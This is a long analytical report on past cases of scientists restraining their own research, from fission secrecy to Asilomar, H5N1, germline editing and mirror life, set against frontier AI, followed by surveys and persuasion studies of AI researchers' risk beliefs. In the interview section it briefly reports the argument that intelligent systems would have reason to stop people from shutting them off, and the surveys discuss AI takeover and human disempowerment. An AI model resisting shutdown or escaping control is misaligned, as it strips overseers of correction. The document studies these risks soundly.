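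A year later, with Europe at war, the American physicists did keep results secret. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors. He also asked Fermi to hide a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption and got it wrong. They switched to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

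In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research that was a step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that a committee of scientists review every paper on fission, circulate sensitive ones privately, and publish them later with their original dates so that nobody lost credit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, with no help from the government. The war explains most of physicists' new willingness to withhold results, and one leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit's plan was also easier to comply with because it relied on a few editors, whereas Szilard's had required every laboratory to trust all the others.

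The physicists stopped publishing but continued the research. Szilard had joined Albert Einstein in alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk. She concluded, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

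One scientist who did leave was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. He asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up on building one. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought people with such reasons were a minority, and most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how their work was used. His departure could hardly have changed their minds, because the project's intelligence chief forbade him to explain it and he had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

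In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) tried to change how America would use the bomb. The seven scientists, all at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, argued that secrecy would protect the country for only a few years and that other nations might overcome its lead in three or four. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. They proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or a barren island before anyone dropped it on a city. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), a panel of other scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, turned them down, seeing "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

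That July, Szilard (1945) asked in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that America not use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed peace terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August, when an official filed it as secret. President Truman never saw it. Oppenheimer talked a colleague out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Many workers at other sites didn't know they were making a bomb, so they had no reason to object.

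In 1939 a handful of physicists could have delayed their whole field by withholding a number, but in 1945, 70 physicists couldn't get a letter to the president. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of the atomic scientists by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, which argues that people can reliably affect such decisions only if they make them themselves. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts that anyone who wants influence should understand the institution they work in.

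### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made recombinant DNA by joining DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Berg was somewhat annoyed but talked to colleagues and shelved the experiment.

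New methods soon made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics that the species lacked, or attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

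The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where AI researchers would agree on principles for their own field in 2017. The organisers doubted that the meeting would reach any agreement. On the last night a law professor explained the legal consequences scientists might face if their experiments hurt somebody, and the next day a large majority voted to resume research under safety rules. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the recommendations. The rules required stricter containment for riskier experiments and postponed a few. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in America, made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence of safety came in.

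Everyone observed the moratorium itself even though nobody enforced it, so funding can't explain why they complied. The request came from some of the most eminent people in a small field, and it covered few experiments, partly because they thought a longer list would put people off. Many scientists also hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from doing it.

The danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, accepts that the people who saw no risk were right, since biologists had by then done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented harm to public health. Sceptics about AI risk can fairly cite this as a case where some of the best scientists in a field warned about their own work, at some personal sacrifice, and were wrong. But many of them had never thought disaster likely, and a small chance of creating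 a new plague was a good enough reason to wait seven months. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

The danger wasn't real, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained it. The rules relied partly on weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory but proved hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. She isn't sure they would have given up much of their work if it had looked moderately dangerous but the evidence had stayed weak.

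At a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, biologists discussed another weakness in its approach. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* explains that the original approach more or less equated safety with keeping organisms inside the laboratory, which doesn't work for organisms people intend to release. AI rules modelled on Asilomar would have the same problem, because companies sell access to their models and some let anyone download them.

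### H5N1 influenza

By late 2011, two research teams had mutated H5N1, a bird flu, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the response. A government advisory board asked journals to leave out details of the work that could help someone make a weapon. In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended it, and it lasted a year.

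The researchers paused because of the "intense public debate" about their work, which they still maintained was safe and important. The advisory board reversed itself in March and recommended publishing both papers in full, by 12 votes to 6 in the more contested case. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, a month before the US government issued its rules for funding such work. The pause gave the NIH time to write most of a policy, but the findings that had caused the alarm were already public.

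The government imposed the next pause. In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been dead and a harmless flu culture contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped funding work that was likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, unless it was urgently needed. One group of scientists called for a halt until somebody had weighed the risks, while another insisted that the work was safe and essential. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review system replaced it. Like the policies before and after it, the pause did not cover privately funded research.

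In 2026 the White House adopted a blunter policy, banning federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that might make any pathogen spread more easily. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation find the wording too vague. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 projects the government had already suspended concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. If researchers can't agree on what to restrict, politicians may decide for them without much care.

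### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. A technique called CRISPR made such editing much easier in the 2010s, and scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s. According to *Trust in Science*, informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised the 1975 meeting, also signed a warning about gene editing (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*).

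In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed the practice was acceptable. They allowed laboratory research to continue. Their statement had moral weight but was not binding.

Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but had not made them public, and the world found out only after the birth.

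The restraint still has value after one breach, since He's punishment gave others a strong reason not to copy him. But a norm that most scientists respect can fail if a single group ignores it and the work is easy to hide. If an AI lab trained a dangerous model in secret, outsiders might likewise learn of it only afterwards. Restraint in germline editing was also easier because almost nobody was making money from it in 2015. By late 2025 an American start-up had raised about $30 million to study editing embryos, so the norm may soon be harder to uphold.

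### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, contain left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In the worst case, it would spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants.

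In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science*. They thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and they asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had wanted to build one. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks. Unlike the researchers in the H5N1 case, who held back without believing the warning, she stopped because she had come to believe it.

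Scientists spent much of 2025 debating how far research on mirror molecules should go. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but a complete set of mirror machinery for making proteins would bring someone much closer to building a living mirror cell. The 2026 US policy bars federal funding for research on mirror life. Researchers who break it can lose their federal money and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet outlawed the research, that scientists are divided over a ban, and that the White House could not control private work unless Congress passed a law.

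The scientists acted while the work was still easy to give up. Collingridge's dilemma, described earlier, suggests that acting so early should be hardest, because people usually can't foresee the harm yet. It helped that the scientists could explain the harm in some detail using what biologists already knew about immunity. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, though, so they haven't had much temptation to resist.

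### What the cases have in common

| Case | Groups able to do it | Money at stake | How easily others notice a breach | Did the capability exist? | Could funders enforce restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Two doing the key experiment in early 1939 | Small, but hopes of nuclear power | Easily, since a breach meant publishing | No | No, the government left it to the physicists |
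| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field, growing fast | Little at first, a whole industry later | Fairly easily once someone published | Yes, in early form | Yes, once the NIH adopted the rules |
| H5N1, 2012–17 | Few | Mainly research grants | With difficulty before publication | Yes | Yes, for public money only |
| Germline editing, from 2015 | Many with the basic skills | Little until recently | With difficulty before a birth | Embryos, but no babies | Partly, alongside national laws |
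| Mirror life, from 2024 | None yet | Little for whole cells | Unclear | No | Yes, for American public money since 2026 |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of companies | Enormous | Big data centres are visible, but work inside them is not | Yes for capable models, no for AI beyond human control | No public funder controls it |

Some patterns are fairly clear, though five cases with so many differences can't show which factor matters most. The scientists always gave up something narrow, such as publishing certain papers or doing a few kinds of experiment, and continued the rest of their field's work. The voluntary pauses in research were short. Recombinant DNA researchers waited seven months and flu researchers a year, and both groups expected to resume.

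Scientists' responses also depended on who was asking for restraint. Joliot-Curie doubted a plan that seemed to come from two refugees, while most biologists in 1974 found it hard to ignore a letter from the leaders of their field. Restraint was also easier to organise where the work had to go through a few people or institutions, such as the journal editors of 1940 or the NIH.

None of these scientists gave up a large and profitable business. Commercial hopes were one of Joliot-Curie's reasons for refusing in 1939. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in banning recombinant DNA research. But Grace found that companies followed the Asilomar rules more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to and more money for safety. Companies may therefore resist rules that make them stop, even if they are good at following safety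 rules that let them carry on.

### Restraint that nobody remembers

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because the weapons governments abandoned get much less attention than the ones they built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need closer study.

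The reasons behind these examples make them less encouraging. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He admits that motives are hard to separate, and he finds that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. Those few still matter because they refute the claim that people always build whatever they can.

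A list of abandoned technologies is biased toward restraint because it leaves out the dangerous technologies that people went on to build. Giving up an expensive weapon of doubtful use is also much easier than giving up a product that customers want. The record of ignored warnings is biased too. If ignoring one had led to human extinction, nobody would be here to record it, so history makes ignoring warnings look safer than it is.

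### How far the comparison with AI holds

Maas writes that it was easier for one country or institution to hold back when the technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions hold weakly or not at all for AI. Labs earn money from each new model before its successor exists, so a lab that stops gives up current revenue as well as uncertain future gains. AI researchers would also find it harder to choose something narrow to give up. Berg could name a few kinds of experiment, but much of the training that makes a model better at writing software probably also makes it better at AI research.

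In other respects AI is easier to restrain than biology. A clinic can edit an embryo with ordinary equipment, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre. So few companies train these models that their leaders could meet in one room. Frontier labs also depend on scarce staff, who could collectively refuse to do the work, whereas Rotblat left alone and in silence.

In 2015, Grace thought AI differed from recombinant DNA because AI researchers seldom led efforts to deal with the risk, and because the danger seemed at least fifteen years away, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had worried about experiments they were about to do. Neither difference holds in 2026, as the computer scientists' letter and the shorter forecasts mentioned earlier show. But Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about catastrophic risks, told Grace that tougher competition and commercial pressure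 had made a voluntary agreement like Asilomar harder to reach, and AI now faces far more of both than it did in 2015.

Both sides can read too much into these cases. Every biologist observed a moratorium that nobody enforced, which counts against the claim that someone else will always do the work. But Asilomar is limited evidence that scientists can govern themselves, because it required little of them and the danger they feared wasn't there.

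Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month, until better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the problem if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. The most serious warnings about AI concern accidents nobody could recover from, so rules that only made accidents rarer, as those of 1975 did, would not be enough.

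## Surveys: what AI researchers believe about the risks

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That category covers both people who would welcome a few months' delay and people who want a permanent ban, so the figure doesn't show majority support for any particular policy. Finer options would separate these groups. For example, in a 2025 survey described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Severin Field asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers, ranging from never to as fast as possible. Still, more than half is a higher share than earlier polls suggested.

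### Opinion in 2024 and 2025

A team at University College London ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses, about 4%. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks.

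The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not".

That goes further than the data allow, because the question left room for only one worry. Someone who puts a 5% chance on human extinction may well name misinformation instead, since it is already happening. The team also counted alignment and control (4%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) as separate categories. Adding them brings the total to at most 10%, which is still a small minority. The survey is therefore good evidence that catastrophe was not most researchers' main worry, but it can't show how many thought it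 was a serious possibility.

The field has also changed a great deal since the survey. Tech Brew pointed out that the answers came in before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they respond. Nobody who replied in July 2024 had seen AI write most of a lab's code or solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise several surveys by other groups. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, polled 475 people for a 2025 report. Of these, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but about 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to fully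 control such systems. One likely reason is that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which would make a halt seem less necessary.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts compared the risks of slow and rapid AI progress. Their forecasts implied that an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity would be about five times as likely if progress were rapid. In that scenario, they attributed roughly two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was, partly because some expected smaller incidents to lead to protective rules first. Even the optimists therefore accepted one of the main premises of the case for slowing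 down, though a person could accept it and still oppose slowing down.

### What changed over the decades, and what didn't

Some computer scientists were already worried about AI in the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from that time in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

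Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended two conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks, but only 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had hosted both conferences, and attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so the overall 18% depends heavily on whom they could reach. This is less of a problem for the 8% average, but that figure comes from only 29 people.

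AI Impacts has repeated its survey with nearly the same questions, so its results are the best record of how researchers' views have changed. In 2016 and 2022, it wrote to researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 edition, reported in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), added three more conferences and a journal. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

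| Year | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | Want safety research to get more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 70% |

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster hardly changed in seven years. Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points, but nearly all of the rise came early. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, 68% already wanted safety to get more priority. ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 came later and seem to have added almost nothing to that support. Researchers' views may still have changed, because the question was whether society should prioritise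 safety research more than it currently does, and the amount of such research was growing. Someone who gave the same answer in 2019 and 2023 was probably asking for a higher level in 2023.

The expected date for human-level AI moved much more, with the median coming 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Habit is a poor explanation, since the median was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022. More likely, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, changed researchers' minds about how fast the field was moving.

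Concern about safety did not always lead researchers to support slowing down. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, half the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research, while 38% chose a faster speed and 27% the current one. Compared with this survey and the AAAI poll, the majority that Sandle reports looks like a real and recent shift. Its size is uncertain because the three polls used different questions and samples.

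### What a median can hide

The most frequently quoted figure, a 5% chance of human extinction, is a median, so half the respondents answered 5% or lower and half answered 5% or higher. Groups with very different views can have the same median.

A steady median is weak evidence that opinion is steady. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 49 put the risk at 0.1%, two at 5% and 49 at 50%. The median is 5%, the same as if all 100 had said 5%, but only two of them gave that answer and the mean is about 25%. If the 49 most worried researchers moved from 50% to 90%, the median would stay at 5%. If only the two in the middle moved to 50%, the median would rise to 50%.

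Researchers' answers vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for the 2023 question about extinction within 100 years, nearly three times the median, and individual estimates ran from almost zero to near certainty. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the roughly 68% who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

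The answers look more like a wide spread than two camps, since many people answered 5% or close to it. Experts do sometimes divide into camps, however. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, polled 350 experts on who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens, with few in between. The difference matters for persuading researchers. If everyone gave a similar answer, one good argument might move everybody a little. If half were worried and the rest put the risk near zero, an argument that only made the worried half more worried would achieve much less than one that reached the others.

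### The dispute over wording

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, and several AI researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would be built, and he argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that researchers' views on existential risk are worth knowing and that at least one survey should ask about them.

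Dietterich's point is fair for questions that assume human-level AI will arrive, including Müller and Bostrom's, but it doesn't explain the 5% median. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. That question doesn't assume human-level AI will arrive, and its median answer was also 5%.

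In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace concedes that the phrase has a different weakness. Disempowerment is different from extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A newspaper that reports the answer as the chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misstates what respondents said.

The survey estimates are also imprecise. One version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and another asked only about cases where people fail to control an AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet in 2022 the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Grace (2022) called this weird and suggested that different people had answered each version and that the median happened to fall near the divide between answers of 5% and 10%. That is probably right, but it means that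 the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% isn't very meaningful.

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a worse problem, which is that estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. If AI researchers behave the same way, their survey answers may partly reflect how people use percentages.

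Grace doubts that the 5% was a mistake. She argues that a person who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, yet many respondents gave 10% or far more. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, which would be odd if thinking more corrected the mistake. These are good reasons to think that most of the worried respondents meant what they said, but AI Impacts could easily check by giving a random half of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

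The institute also misreported a result from its own expert panel, which it questions repeatedly to track how individuals change their minds. It asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that these were different quantities, and the institute corrected its report.

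### Who answers, and who pays

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. If the 85% who did not answer in 2023 had all thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone invited would be zero. The results represent everyone invited only if the people who replied hold similar views to those who didn't.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that the people who answered the AI Impacts survey don't represent the field. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she thinks replies come disproportionately from junior people and those keen to be heard. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants may rank the risks very differently.

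To reduce this kind of bias, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", sent reminders, and paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction. The most persuasive evidence against such bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, though worry about extinction is unlikely to have motivated them to reply.

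This makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the result. Some sceptics may still have stayed away, as Dietterich did after reading the questions. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined its 2024 survey, only 12 answered. Two of them said they declined because they expected such research to do harm, for instance by drawing attention away from other risks.

The University College London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 4.3% of the people invited gave usable answers. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. Grace also complains that they excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. They kept only those from respondents who had ticked a consent box. That is a legitimate reason to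 leave answers out, but it may still have skewed the sample a little.

Critics also distrust AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long worried about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for AI. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then put the bias back. AI Impacts publishes its questions, so a critic with other funders could check for bias by asking them again.

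### Experts as forecasters

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field over long periods. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Small changes in wording can also shift their predictions by decades. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but of fully automating every occupation only by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks.

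Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills. The forecasters were mainly junior professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, and three quarters of them gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy is weak evidence that they judge the pace of progress well, but it gives little reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, because no one can build a track record of predicting extinction.

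Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that the surveys are still useful because they disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters at all, and value their own survey for what it reveals about researchers' present concerns. Both sides therefore treat the answers as evidence about researchers more than about the future.

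### Which researchers, and what they would do

Few of these answers come from researchers at frontier labs, who matter most to whether the field can change course. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and those in industry did not necessarily work at frontier labs. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both industry and academia in 2023, but the two groups may differ on recursive self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on 25 interviews, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than frontier lab researchers.

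The surveys also cover few Chinese researchers. Only 8% of the London team's respondents worked in China, and the questionnaire was in English. AI Impacts found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who did expected human-level AI sooner and rated the risk higher than others did. This counts against the assumption that worry about AI is peculiar to the West, but "Asia" covers many countries, and people who studied there may now work elsewhere.

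Researchers' beliefs about the risks also don't always lead them to want restraint. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Different people within the group may hold these two views, though some may hold both, like the lab founders who expect danger and want to build AGI first.

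Two thirds of the same respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. Agreeing required nothing of them, and an anonymous questionnaire can't show who would turn down a job or refuse a task. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would ask lab researchers whether they would walk out if enough of their counterparts at other labs did the same. Their answers would be better evidence of what they would do, though saying yes would still require no sacrifice until the others had signed.

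## Interviews and experiments: what changes researchers' minds

Surveys record what researchers believe at one moment. To learn what would change their beliefs, someone has to give them an argument, evidence or an opponent to debate, and then ask them again. Few people have tried this. Most of the studies are small, and several were run by people who were already worried about AI.

### An hour of conversation

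In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who supports AI safety work, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and consisted mainly of Gates presenting arguments about risk and the researchers discussing them. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and another was that they will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were divided about both.

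Gates contacted them again five or six months later. By then, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. They responded before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so its release can't explain their answers.

That is a lot for one hour, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them. A "lasting effect" could also be in either direction. The 15% figure is more interesting because it concerns what people did, though a new action might be as small as reading a paper.

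During the interviews, Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. That share overstates the effect, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. People without a settled view were probably easier to persuade. Of 30 researchers who said at some point that AI as capable as people would never arrive, nine eventually gave a date for it.

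Few of the researchers Gates interviewed were ready to change what they worked on. Of the 55 who answered a question about alignment research, 13 might have been interested, and nearly all of those 13 said they would need more information, a specific problem or some incentive. Others said that it wasn't their job, or that they would first have to see the danger in existing systems. Many assumed that governments, AI companies or somebody else was dealing with the risks, much as people in the smoke-filled room experiment were reassured by each other's calm.

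### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far longer to persuade each other, running from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting each other's forecasts.

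The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

The participants exchanged millions of words and hardly changed their views (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). This is odd, because two careful people who trust each other and pool their evidence should end up closer together. Each should treat the other's confidence as a reason for doubt. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Its evidence is that the people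 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would make the same forecasts.

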